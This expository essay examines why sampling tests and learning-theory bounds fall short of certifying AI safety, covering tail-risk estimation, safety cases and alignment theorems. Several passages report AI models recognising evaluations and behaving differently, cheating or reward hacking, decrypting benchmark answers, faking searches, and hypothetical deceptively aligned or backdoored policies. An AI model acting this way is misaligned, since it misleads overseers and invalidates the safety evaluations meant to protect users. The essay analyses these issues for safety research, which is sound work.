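Repeated sampling can reveal failures that a single test misses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each request, 1.6 per cent of the requests produced a harmful response. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74 per cent produced at least one. If each try has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, a test that asks once will almost certainly miss it, but a user who automates 10,000 tries has a 63 per cent chance of getting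 at least one. Rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Optimizing against a reward model already changes the responses, and an agent's actions also change the inputs it receives next. Suppose an agent errs on 1 per cent of steps in situations like those in its tests, but an error takes it into unfamiliar situations where it errs at every step. At the test error rate, it would make an average of one error over 100 steps, but the expected number is about 37.

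Ordinary changes in usage can be much milder. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI uses to forecast how a new model will behave. The method takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes the last response, and has the new model write its own. For GPT-5.4, using conversations with GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.4 itself changed the estimated rate of each of 20 kinds of misbehavior by a factor of at most about 2.5. Williams and colleagues warn that this result does not show robustness to a sudden change in what models can do.

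Distributionally robust training prepares a model for shifts up to a chosen size. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) changes the DPO objective from the average loss on the training distribution to the worst average loss on any distribution within a set distance of it. If the distance is a KL divergence of 0.1, prompts that make up 1 per cent of the training distribution can grow to about 8 per cent. In practice the KL version reweights the collected comparisons, so a kind of prompt that appears in none of them gets no weight. A second version uses the Wasserstein distance, which also lets the examples change by a limited amount.

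For policies that are log-linear in known features, the error in the estimated parameters falls as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data, instead of the usual four. In experiments with Llama models of 1 to 8 billion weights, the robust versions of DPO did better than ordinary DPO when the models were evaluated on different qualities from those favored in the training data. The theorem doesn't establish how large a shift a developer should prepare for, and even the lowest achievable worst-case loss may still be high.

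### Two policies with the same certificate

Let π be a policy that behaves well on every prompt. Let π′ give the same responses as π on every prompt that the test distribution D can produce, and harmful responses on all others. Any sample from D gives the same results for both policies, so a procedure that certifies π with 95 per cent probability certifies π′ with the same probability. More tests from D, better graders or a tighter theorem can't distinguish the two policies. The certificate is correct in both cases, because both policies have a low error rate on D.

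This indistinguishability argument holds whatever the policies' aims are. π′ could be a tax assistant that keeps applying this year's rules after they change. It could also be a model that pursues a goal of its own and behaves well only until it is deployed, a possibility known as deceptive alignment.

Few real test distributions exclude a prompt completely, but the argument also holds when the overlap is small. If the two policies differ only on prompts with a total probability of q under D, then n tests include such a prompt with probability at most nq. If q is one in ten million and n is 3,000, that probability is at most 0.03 per cent. The same prompts could make up a tenth of the traffic in deployment.

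None of this shows that π′ is likely. Training might favor π because π is simpler, and a developer might find evidence against π′ in the network's internal activity. But these are additional premises that the certificate does not establish.

A developer could also choose the most informative prompts instead of sampling from D, which is called active learning. If each question rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, 100 questions are enough to pick one out of 2^100. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* describes a case where active learning is much slower. If every wrong hypothesis differs from the right one on a single input, and that input is different for each, a question can eliminate at most one of them. The essay suggests preferring the hypothesis with the shortest description, but leaves open whether that works.

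### Models that recognize tests

A policy that behaves differently in tests needs some cue that it is being tested, and models have become good at finding such cues. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It reports the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest. Writing style may explain part of this performance, since 11 per cent of the variation in ratings of real transcripts depended on which model had written them.

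Williams and colleagues found a starker contrast on OpenAI's own data. GPT-5.2 classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. Its reasoning relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

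Developers can't measure how often a model recognizes a test just by counting how often it says so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. From the first model to the second, the share of evaluations that the model identified when asked afterwards rose from 12.5 to 45.5 per cent, while the share in which it mentioned being evaluated without being asked fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activity of each of the six models studied.

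A model's recognition that it is being tested undermines a certificate only if it changes the model's behavior, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in agent safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect from models that behave well only when observed. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. At least in these tests, a model's guess about the purpose of a task mattered more than its awareness of being tested.

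*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a small experiment that suggests the opposite. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, placed in an environment that tempts it to cheat on a task, cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When one line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 per cent). The result comes from a single environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, a developer who ran 300 tests with that line included could certify a cheating rate of at most about 10 per cent for a model that cheats a third of the time without it.

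Anthropic audited the related model Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43 per cent of the audit transcripts, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the choices, in direction or size. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

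The effect is clearer in some tests of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

One remedy is to make tests look like real use. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations with GPT-5.2, three measures of evaluation awareness stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in actual use. For kinds of misbehavior whose frequency changed by at least half between models, the method also predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 per cent of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, it was no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

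Some problems were still discovered only after deployment. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models sometimes used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if they had searched for something. A later replay showed that the method would have revealed this "calculator hacking" before release. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but real traffic in early 2026 contained 35.2. More simulated conversations would not have prevented this error, which came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments. A confidence interval around 1.7 would have been valid only for the simulation.

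### The number of tests for a rare harm

Suppose now that tests and deployment have exactly the same distribution. Certifying with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, by the rule of three. A model with exactly that failure rate would fail about a thousand times in a billion uses.

| Certified failure rate | Tests without a failure | Expected failures in a billion uses, at the limit |
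|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

If even one failure would be unacceptable, the failure rate in the last row is too high, because a model that fails at that rate has a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure in deployment. Reducing the chance to 5 per cent requires a failure rate of about one in 20 billion. Certifying that rate takes 60 billion tests without a failure, which is sixty times the number of times people will use the model.

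Grading three million responses at one minute each would also take a person about 25 working years. An automatic grader is faster, but one that wrongly rejects one good response in 10,000 would raise 300 false alarms, which someone would have to check.

Giving catastrophes more weight in the loss function doesn't reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose one catastrophe counts as much as a million ordinary errors. To show that catastrophes add at most one unit to the average loss, we have to show that they happen at most once in a million uses, which again takes three million tests without a catastrophe.

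Simulated deployment has the same limit. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10 per cent). *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) surveys methods that try to estimate such rates without first observing a failure.

### Forecasting failures that tests have not shown

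A prompt that produced a safe response still had some probability of producing a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict what will happen with many more prompts. A developer can often calculate the probabilities without seeing a failure, because a language model assigns a probability to any text, including a specific harmful answer.

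Let p be the highest such probability among n prompts. Extreme-value theory suggests that, for many distributions, ln(−ln p) decreases linearly with ln n. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4 in absolute value. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60. A developer could foresee a serious problem from 1,000 prompts that all produced safe answers. The actual method fits the line to the ten highest probabilities in the sample.

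Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Over all sample sizes, 72 per cent of the forecasts were that accurate, and 34 per cent of the forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the probabilities, gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time.

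These are good results for such a difficult problem, but they are forecasts, not bounds. No theorem establishes how many prompts are needed before the straight line becomes accurate. The tests extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, under the assumption that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as evaluation prompts. If a model misbehaves only after a secret password, the ten highest probabilities might show no sign of it.

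Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a model will respond harmfully to a single prompt. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample responses from that version, and weight them to correct for the difference. If a harmful response is a thousand times as likely under the unsafe version, each occurrence counts as one thousandth. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. The estimate is correct on average. But if the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of harm that the original can produce, a sample of ordinary size will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low.

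Wu and Hilton (2024) studied much smaller probabilities in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often a small language model would output a particular token when given random inputs from a fully specified distribution. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times to establish the true probabilities, which lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The estimation methods they tested could run the model only 65,536 times.

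Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, was the most accurate method, but it fails when it can't find such inputs. The other approach extrapolates from the model's internal activity and needs no example of the failure. One version splits each recorded pattern of activity into two parts and recombines the parts as if they were independent, which turns 65,536 patterns into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This version was more accurate than ordinary sampling.

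Wu and Hilton still want methods of this second kind because a deceptively aligned model might respond to a trigger that no search would find. They compare this to a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy, because hashes behave like random numbers.

Wu and Hilton suggest testing for this with an input distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input the model could receive in use. That would answer the indistinguishability argument in principle, since no prompt would lie outside the test distribution. In practice, a particular 100-token trigger could have a probability near 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ under such a distribution, and the experiments only covered probabilities down to 10⁻⁹. The experiments also used models with at most four layers, inputs of independently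 chosen tokens, and single-token outputs.

Even in this simple setting, the estimates can mislead. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no examples and returns zero, while the recombination method tends to overestimate. Their own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, so a probability of 10⁻⁹ could be estimated in nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. This method often had the smallest error when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted for much more, as they might in a safety audit, the recombination method could perform better.

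### Ordinary errors and catastrophes

If nobody can certify a catastrophic failure rate directly, a developer can try to use the model only where no single failure is catastrophic. In 2021, Paul Christiano distinguished low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions do little damage, from high-stakes settings, where one bad decision may be catastrophic. Good average performance is a reasonable goal when the stakes are low, but in a high-stakes setting the model has to avoid certain failures entirely, including on inputs unlike any it has seen.

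*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines a setting as low-stakes if r·k is small compared with everything at stake, where r is the largest loss a single decision can cause and k is the number of decisions between rounds of retraining. Training continues throughout deployment, so when the inputs change, the model makes mistakes only until the next round corrects them. If the training signal is perfect, the model's total loss over T decisions exceeds an aligned system's by at most about r·k·√T.

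For a million decisions with retraining after every ten, the bound averages 1 per cent of r per decision, ignoring constants. With retraining only after every thousand, the average equals r and the bound is vacuous. An imperfect training signal that misses a fraction ε′ of errors adds at most r·ε′ per decision, however long training continues. If r is the harm from a catastrophe, an average of 1 per cent of r per decision is not reassuring, because the first error may be the catastrophe.

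A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to sabotage it. Developers train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a simulated human judge decides who wins. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
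2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. In this setting, an error rate of ε can't lead to an unacceptable outcome.

The fourth claim depends on how the company uses the agent. The agent works for, say, 12 hours in a data center with no outside connection, then sends back a research paper. The developers then check the paper in repeated debates and reset the data center. Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent chose every error to do as much damage as possible, and argue that successful sabotage would still require many bad actions in a single run.

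Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, ε is 1 per cent, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. A run then has ten bad actions on average, and if errors are independent, the probability of 30 or more is below one in a million. But the average error rate would also be 1 per cent if every action were bad in one run out of a hundred and no actions were bad in the others. The fourth claim therefore needs a limit on errors within each run, which the average doesn't provide. Retraining during the run can help if it happens often enough and the debates detect the errors. The resets are meant to stop the agent from coordinating its errors across runs, though Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the resets.

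They don't think current techniques make the argument strong. The largest gap is in the first claim, because nobody yet knows how to show that a model isn't deliberately avoiding strategies that training would reward. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more generally for paying too little attention to risk over a system's whole life, which is central in established safety engineering.

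In high-stakes settings, the third and fourth claims both fail. Buhl and colleagues hope to extend the method by having the agent propose many candidate actions and using debate to evaluate them before it carries one out, so that errors are corrected before they cause harm. They expect this to help with the third claim but not to fully repair the fourth, since even a small error rate among the chosen actions can include an error that causes serious harm.

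## Theorems about how much feedback alignment would need

Some papers use learning theory to study whether aligning AI systems with human values is feasible at all. Several prove or claim lower bounds and conclude that full alignment is infeasible. Others prove that an aligned policy exists and derive the resources it would require.

### Lower bounds and existence results

A lower bound shows that, on some instance of a problem, every method must do at least a certain amount of work. For example, any method that always finds a name in a randomly ordered list of a million must sometimes check nearly every entry. If the list is alphabetical, 20 checks are enough. The lower bound for searching lists is correct, but it matters only for lists that resemble the unsorted one.

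An existence result shows that some method always succeeds with a given amount of feedback. Similarly, reading an alphabetical list of a million names from top to bottom always finds the name within a million checks. This doesn't show that searching the list is hard, because a million is only the number of checks that one slow method needs. A claim that alignment is intractable therefore needs a lower bound and a reason to think that real human values resemble the hard instance used to prove it. To support the claim that alignment is feasible, an existence result must require an amount of feedback that people can provide and rest on assumptions that they can meet.

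### Agreement between people and AI systems

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) models alignment as a conversation among N agents, some human and some AI, about M objectives such as helpfulness or privacy. Each objective is a function f that gives each of D possible states (for example, a prompt and what the AI did with it) a value between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about the state, exchange messages and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They agree when, for every objective and every pair of agents, their expected values of f differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

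All agents share the same f, so they can disagree only about facts. Raters who want different answers to the same question, like the 60/40 population discussed earlier, fit the framework only if one treats "what is good" as an unknown fact that everyone could in principle be persuaded of. The agents may also all converge on the same wrong value.

The main lower bound is that for some objectives and beliefs, every protocol must exchange at least a constant times MN² log(1/ε) bits. An earlier version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), contains the proof. In the proof, each agent privately holds a random number, and the objective is the sum of these numbers, scaled so that each contributes up to one half. To agree on the sum, two agents must exchange at least roughly log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)) bits, which is 5.6 bits for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. This step is sound,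 at least up to a constant.

The next step multiplies that figure by the number of pairs, as if every pair had to communicate separately. With 1,000 agents this gives 2.8 million bits. But each agent could instead tell a coordinator which of 50 equal intervals its number lies in (6 bits), and the coordinator could send each agent the total of the interval numbers (16 bits). Any two agents' expected sums would then differ by at most 0.01, after about 22,000 bits in total. The number of bits in this example grows roughly as N log N, not N². Some other objective might require N², but the proof doesn't contain one. And if the sum is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the published framework requires, any two of the 1,000 agents agree to within 0.001 before anyone sends a message.

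The growth with M is better supported, because the proof gives each objective its own unrelated set of numbers. It is also modest, since the bound for two agents and a million objectives is 5.6 million bits, less than a megabyte. Nayebi reaches an intractable number of bits by considering cases such as a separate objective for every state of the world. Real objectives overlap far more than the ones in the proof. A label about honesty in medical answers also carries information about honesty in legal ones, and a language model has already learned a great deal from its training text about what people value, without any work from the raters.

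Nayebi gets a much larger bound, MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) up to a constant, for a narrower class of protocols in which the agents first build a common prior over all D states and no single bit may change the relative likelihood of two states by more than a fixed factor. Here ν measures how far apart the agents' starting beliefs are. If the states are texts of 100 tokens, D is about 10^470, so no such protocol is feasible. But people can agree on an average without first agreeing on the probability of every state. As in a test on fresh data, about 18,400 random examples are enough to estimate an average to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, however large D is.

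On the positive side, Nayebi proves that agents with unlimited computing power can always reach agreement, using a number of messages of order

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

With 10 objectives, 100 agents, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the second term of the upper bound alone is 4 × 10^23, while the general lower bound is about 660,000 bits, ignoring constants in both. Nayebi describes the two bounds as tight up to polynomial terms for broad classes of protocols, but in this example those terms account for a difference of more than a factor of 10^17.

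For two agents with limited computing power, one objective and very loose tolerances, the paper gives an upper bound of about 10^(10^13) calls to basic subroutines. The calculation again involves the slow search through the list. The bound applies to one procedure, in which the agents imitate ideal Bayesian reasoners closely enough to pass a statistical test. It doesn't show that limited agents need anything like that much computation to agree.

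Nayebi also concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. The supporting proposition for limited agents concerns two agents whose beliefs differ by only about e^(−D). A protocol that relies on sampling needs about e^D draws to detect the difference, for the same reason that certifying a tiny failure rate takes a huge number of tests. However, a difference that small hardly changes the expected value of any objective between 0 and 1. The proposition also includes no model of a policy that finds and exploits the states that samples miss. Like the theorem of Fluri and colleagues that sometimes no data distribution is safe, it establishes that a failure is possible, but not that training would produce it.

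The practical advice is to agree on a small set of objectives and to concentrate oversight on the states where errors do most harm. Both recommendations are sensible, and the linear growth in M gives the first some support. Nayebi does not settle which small set would be enough for safety, apart from a proposal for corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to accept correction and shutdown) in follow-up work.

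### Representing everyone and resisting attack

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, also recommend a small core of values, but they start from a stronger claim, the alignment trilemma. They argue that no RLHF system for a large population can be representative, robust and tractable at once. A system is tractable if the data and computation it needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

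They call a policy ε-representative if its value estimated from the reward model is within ε of its average value to the whole population. This condition is weaker than its name suggests. A policy that everyone dislikes satisfies it if the estimate is equally low, and a policy that is excellent for most people but terrible for a minority can satisfy it too. For one fixed policy and values between 0 and 1, about 18,400 randomly chosen people are again enough to check the condition at ε = 0.01, whether the population is a million or eight billion.

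A policy is δ-robust if, under a random perturbation, its average value stays above a chosen minimum with probability at least 1 − δ. A perturbation can be an attack, a batch of corrupted labels or a change in the inputs. If a developer can draw perturbations at random and measure the result, the rule of three applies, and 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to certify δ = 0.001. Sahoo and colleagues argue that robustness takes too many samples to be practical, but their argument replaces the random perturbation with the worst possible one, which is a far stronger requirement. They put the number of samples at |A| · |H|/ε² or more, where |A| is the number of perturbations and |H| the number of people. That is roughly the number needed to test every perturbation on every person, and they don't show that every other method needs as many.

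The central claim is that representativeness and robustness together require at least on the order of

κ · 2^d / (ε²nδ)

operations, where d is the number of dimensions of context and n is the size of the population. Sahoo and colleagues say that they derive this bound, but they give no proof, and they label their statement of the trilemma "informal". The formula also has an odd feature. Because n is in the denominator, a larger population makes alignment cheaper. With κ = 1, d = 50, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the cost is about 10^16 operations for a million people and 1.4 × 10^12 for eight billion. A modern AI chip can perform 10^16 operations in about ten seconds.

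The number of labels needed would grow exponentially with the number of features if preferences in different contexts were unrelated. Fifty yes-or-no features define about 10^15 contexts, and each would need its own labels. If the reward is instead a weighted sum of the features, the bounds for linear rewards apply, and the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of features. The 2^d therefore reflects a modelling choice about how unrelated human preferences are across contexts.

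Sahoo and colleagues also say that developers collect 10^3 to 10^4 labels, while global representation would need 10^7 to 10^8. The first range is too low even for InstructGPT in 2022, which had 33,000 training prompts for its reward model and at least six comparisons for each. They don't derive the second range, but a different definition of representativeness could lead to it. If the estimate had to be within 0.01 separately in each of 1,000 cultural or demographic groups, about 18 million opinions would be enough. That definition would be better than theirs, but the number of opinions needed would grow in proportion to the number of groups, not exponentially.

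They acknowledge that their worst-case reasoning may overstate the requirements in particular settings and that they have no empirical validation. Their underlying worry, that a small and similar group of raters can't represent the world's population, doesn't depend on the trilemma. The distortion limit of Gölz and colleagues is a better-founded result about representing a varied population, because it is proved and holds however many comparisons a developer collects.

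### Verifying that a policy is safe

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) goes further and presents five "pillars of impossibility" for safe and highly capable AI. The most substantial one concerns verification. For any logical formula with m yes-or-no variables, one can build a policy that acts safely on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. Checking that the policy is safe on every input is then the same as checking that the formula is always true. This problem is coNP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

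The reduction is correct, but it covers only extremely small error rates. A policy that is unsafe on a single input has an error rate of 2^(−m), and the proof applies only to tolerances below that. This hard range shrinks as m grows, so Yao is wrong to argue that it includes a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ for any sufficiently complex system. A tolerance of 10⁻⁹ is below 2^(−m) only if m is at most 29, and a computer can check all 2^29 inputs, about 540 million. For m = 100, three billion random tests without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 10⁻⁹.

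Yao's argument also rests on the claim that safe policies have measure zero, so randomly chosen weights have zero probability of being safe. Yao extends this result from perfect safety to every positive tolerance ε. The extension assumes that any policy with an error of at most ε also has an error of at most some smaller number, but the implication holds only in the other direction. In the paper's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen policies (0.372 per cent) met a tolerance of 1 per cent, which contradicts the extended result. A related theorem, that training almost never reaches the safe set, assumes as an axiom that the set is thin.

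The statistical pillar, that learning about rare disasters from experience takes a huge number of examples, is sound but familiar.

### A policy with a guarantee

In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) seek a positive result for an AI agent that sets things like tax rates and public spending. In each period, every member of society has a utility within fixed bounds, and a formula such as the average combines these utilities into a single measure of welfare. A discount factor γ below 1 gives later periods less weight. A policy is probably approximately aligned if, from any given state, its expected total welfare is within ε of the best achievable with probability at least 1 − δ.

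Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that such a policy exists by constructing one. The agent has a world model, which estimates how likely each next state is after each action. For every available action, the agent simulates K possible next states and asks n people how satisfied they would be in them. It then draws C simulated next states and repeats the procedure from each, for H steps. Finally, it takes the action with the highest estimated welfare.

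The guarantee requires an extremely accurate world model. For every state and every action, the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's must be below

ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8R²),

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible total welfare. With γ = 0.9 and ε equal to 10 per cent of R, the limit is 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. By Pinsker's inequality, a model fails this condition if it is wrong about the probability of any event by more than 0.025 percentage points. No economic forecast comes close. Nobody could confirm that a model meets the condition either, since measuring its error exactly requires knowing the true probabilities.

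The computation needed for planning doesn't depend on the number of possible states, which is an advantage over bounds that grow with D, but it grows exponentially with the horizon H. With the same γ and ε, δ = 0.05, only two actions and a perfect world model, the formulas give H = 64 and more than 10^700 simulated states for a single decision. Each further step in the horizon multiplies that number by about 10^11. If γ is 0.99, which gives the future more weight, H rises to about 900 and the permitted error of the world model falls by a factor of 10,000. If the goal is average welfare in a country of one million people and γ = 0.9, planning would also require asking about 999,300 of them to evaluate the simulated states.

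These numbers come from an upper bound, so a better algorithm might need far less. Berdoz and Wattenhofer suggest that the amount of planning needed could be reduced, but they see no such remedy for the world model. They also doubt that their policy could be a primary tool for social decisions. The theorem also assumes that people's preferences never change and that they can judge a complete description of society. It excludes the rule that measures welfare by the worst-off person, because a sample of people may leave that person out.

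They therefore propose a weaker goal, a "safe" policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, each action it takes must lead, on average, to states from which some policy could still achieve a chosen level of welfare. A filter can make any existing AI agent safe in this sense by blocking actions whose estimated value doesn't exceed the required level by a margin. A less accurate world model requires a larger margin. With γ = 0.9 and utilities between 0 and 1, total welfare can't exceed 10. If the KL divergence may be as high as 0.01, the part of the margin that covers errors in the world model is already 14, so the filter blocks every action and the agent does nothing, though the guarantee still holds.

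### Worst cases and typical cases

The hard instances behind these negative results have almost no structure. The agents' numbers in Nayebi's proof are independent, the 2^d count treats every context as unrelated to the others, and Yao's policies follow arbitrary logical formulas. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no learner does well on every problem of this kind. Deep learning works because many real problems have structure. For example, networks that can memorize random labels still generalize when trained on real ones. Human preferences evidently have some structure too, since raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's even on prompts from new customers.

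That evidence concerns average performance. Yao argues that good average performance offers little reassurance with advanced AI, because a capable system searches for edge cases and so makes the worst case common. This is a good argument about inputs and actions, and it fits what happens when a policy exploits the errors of its reward model. It is a much weaker defense of lower bounds on learning, because those bounds take the worst case over possible human values, and an AI system that searches for loopholes doesn't make people's values harder to learn.

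Verification is different, because whoever builds a policy can deliberately choose a hard instance. Yao describes a policy with a backdoor controlled by a secret cryptographic key. That policy misbehaves on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would expose it 99.9 per cent of the time. But any feasible number of random tests would miss a backdoor that opens only for one long password, and with good cryptography this would be true for almost every password. The complexity theorems don't address whether ordinary training could produce something similar, which is an empirical question.

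The hardness results cover arbitrary policies, but developers also have some choice about which policy they deploy. They can restrict a model until a guarantee becomes possible, as Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues did, though this makes the model somewhat less accurate.

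## Common errors in presenting the bounds as safety guarantees

Most theorems about learning from human feedback are correct, but short summaries of them tend to drop an assumption or replace a technical term with an everyday one. The same few mistakes recur, sometimes in the papers that prove the theorems.

### "With δ = 0.05, the chance of disaster is 5 per cent"

δ bounds the probability of an unlucky sample, for which the theorem's conclusion fails. A disaster can happen without an unlucky sample, and an unlucky sample need not lead to a disaster.

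Berdoz and Wattenhofer's term for an AI agent that governs, "probably approximately aligned", makes it easy to mistake the bound for a safety guarantee, because a policy with δ = 0.05 sounds 95 per cent likely to be aligned. Their own gloss, "near-optimal", is more accurate. Even a policy with δ = 0, which they prove exists given a good enough world model, can risk the worst outcome. If ε is 10 per cent of the difference between the best and worst possible total welfare, a policy with a 90 per cent chance of leading to the best possible future and a 10 per cent chance of leading to the worst satisfies the definition with δ = 0. A correct summary for δ = 0.05 would be that, with probability at least 95 per cent, the policy's expected welfare is within ε of the best achievable.

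A theorem can bound the probability of catastrophe only if its loss measures that probability. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines an agent's payoff in each round as its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. In reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, so the agent never observes these payoffs and instead learns by asking a mentor what to do.

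### "Every action is safe"

ε usually limits an average, but summaries often turn it into a statement about each answer or action. The abstract by Berdoz and Wattenhofer describes a filter for AI agents as "ensuring all its actions are verifiably safe for the society". Their introduction explains that the filter blocks actions that "might lead to a state where even the optimal policy is unsatisfactory".

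The formal definition is weaker, because it averages over the states that an action may lead to. Suppose the required welfare is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. An action has a 90 per cent chance of leading to a state where society can reach 10, and a 10 per cent chance of leading to one where it cannot get above 0. The average is 9, so the action counts as safe. The abstract could have read: "With high probability, each permitted action leads, on average, to states from which society can still reach the required welfare."

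### "The error falls as 1/√n, so more data will fix it"

Theorists often state a rate first and leave the factors that don't depend on n for later. In their introduction, Zhu and colleagues give the regret of their pessimistic policy as proportional to √((d + ln(1/δ))/n), "under certain coverage assumption", and label this version informal. The full theorem, a few pages later, multiplies the rate by the coverage coefficient Λ, an unspecified constant C, and 1/γ, which grows with the range of rewards.

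With 1,000 features, a million comparisons and δ = 0.05, the informal rate is 0.03. If rewards lie between −5 and 5 and Λ is 10, the full bound is about 48 times C. Regret cannot exceed 10 in this example, so the bound is vacuous unless C is small. An accurate short version would keep the factors C and Λ/γ: "The regret is at most C(Λ/γ)√((d + ln(1/δ))/n), for a constant C that we do not calculate."

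### "The theory validates the method that developers use"

Zhu and colleagues write in their abstract that their results "validate the empirical success of existing RLHF algorithms in InstructGPT". They note in a footnote that InstructGPT can also train the feature function φ when it fits the reward model, but that their analysis keeps φ fixed and trains only the last layer. Their theorem about good policies also concerns a pessimistic algorithm, while OpenAI used PPO with a KL penalty.

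The theory supports one specific choice in InstructGPT, splitting each ranking into pairs. A fair summary would be that, when the features are fixed and the true reward is linear in them, this method's reward estimates for pairs like those compared improve with more data.

The gap is wider in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), whose abstract introduces an approach that makes models produce safe responses "almost surely, i.e., with a probability approaching one". In probability theory, "almost surely" means with probability exactly one. The method gives each response a safety budget, subtracts a cost as the model writes, and assigns an infinite penalty if the budget runs out. A policy with a finite expected penalty therefore stays within the budget with probability one, because any positive chance of running out would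 make the expected penalty infinite.

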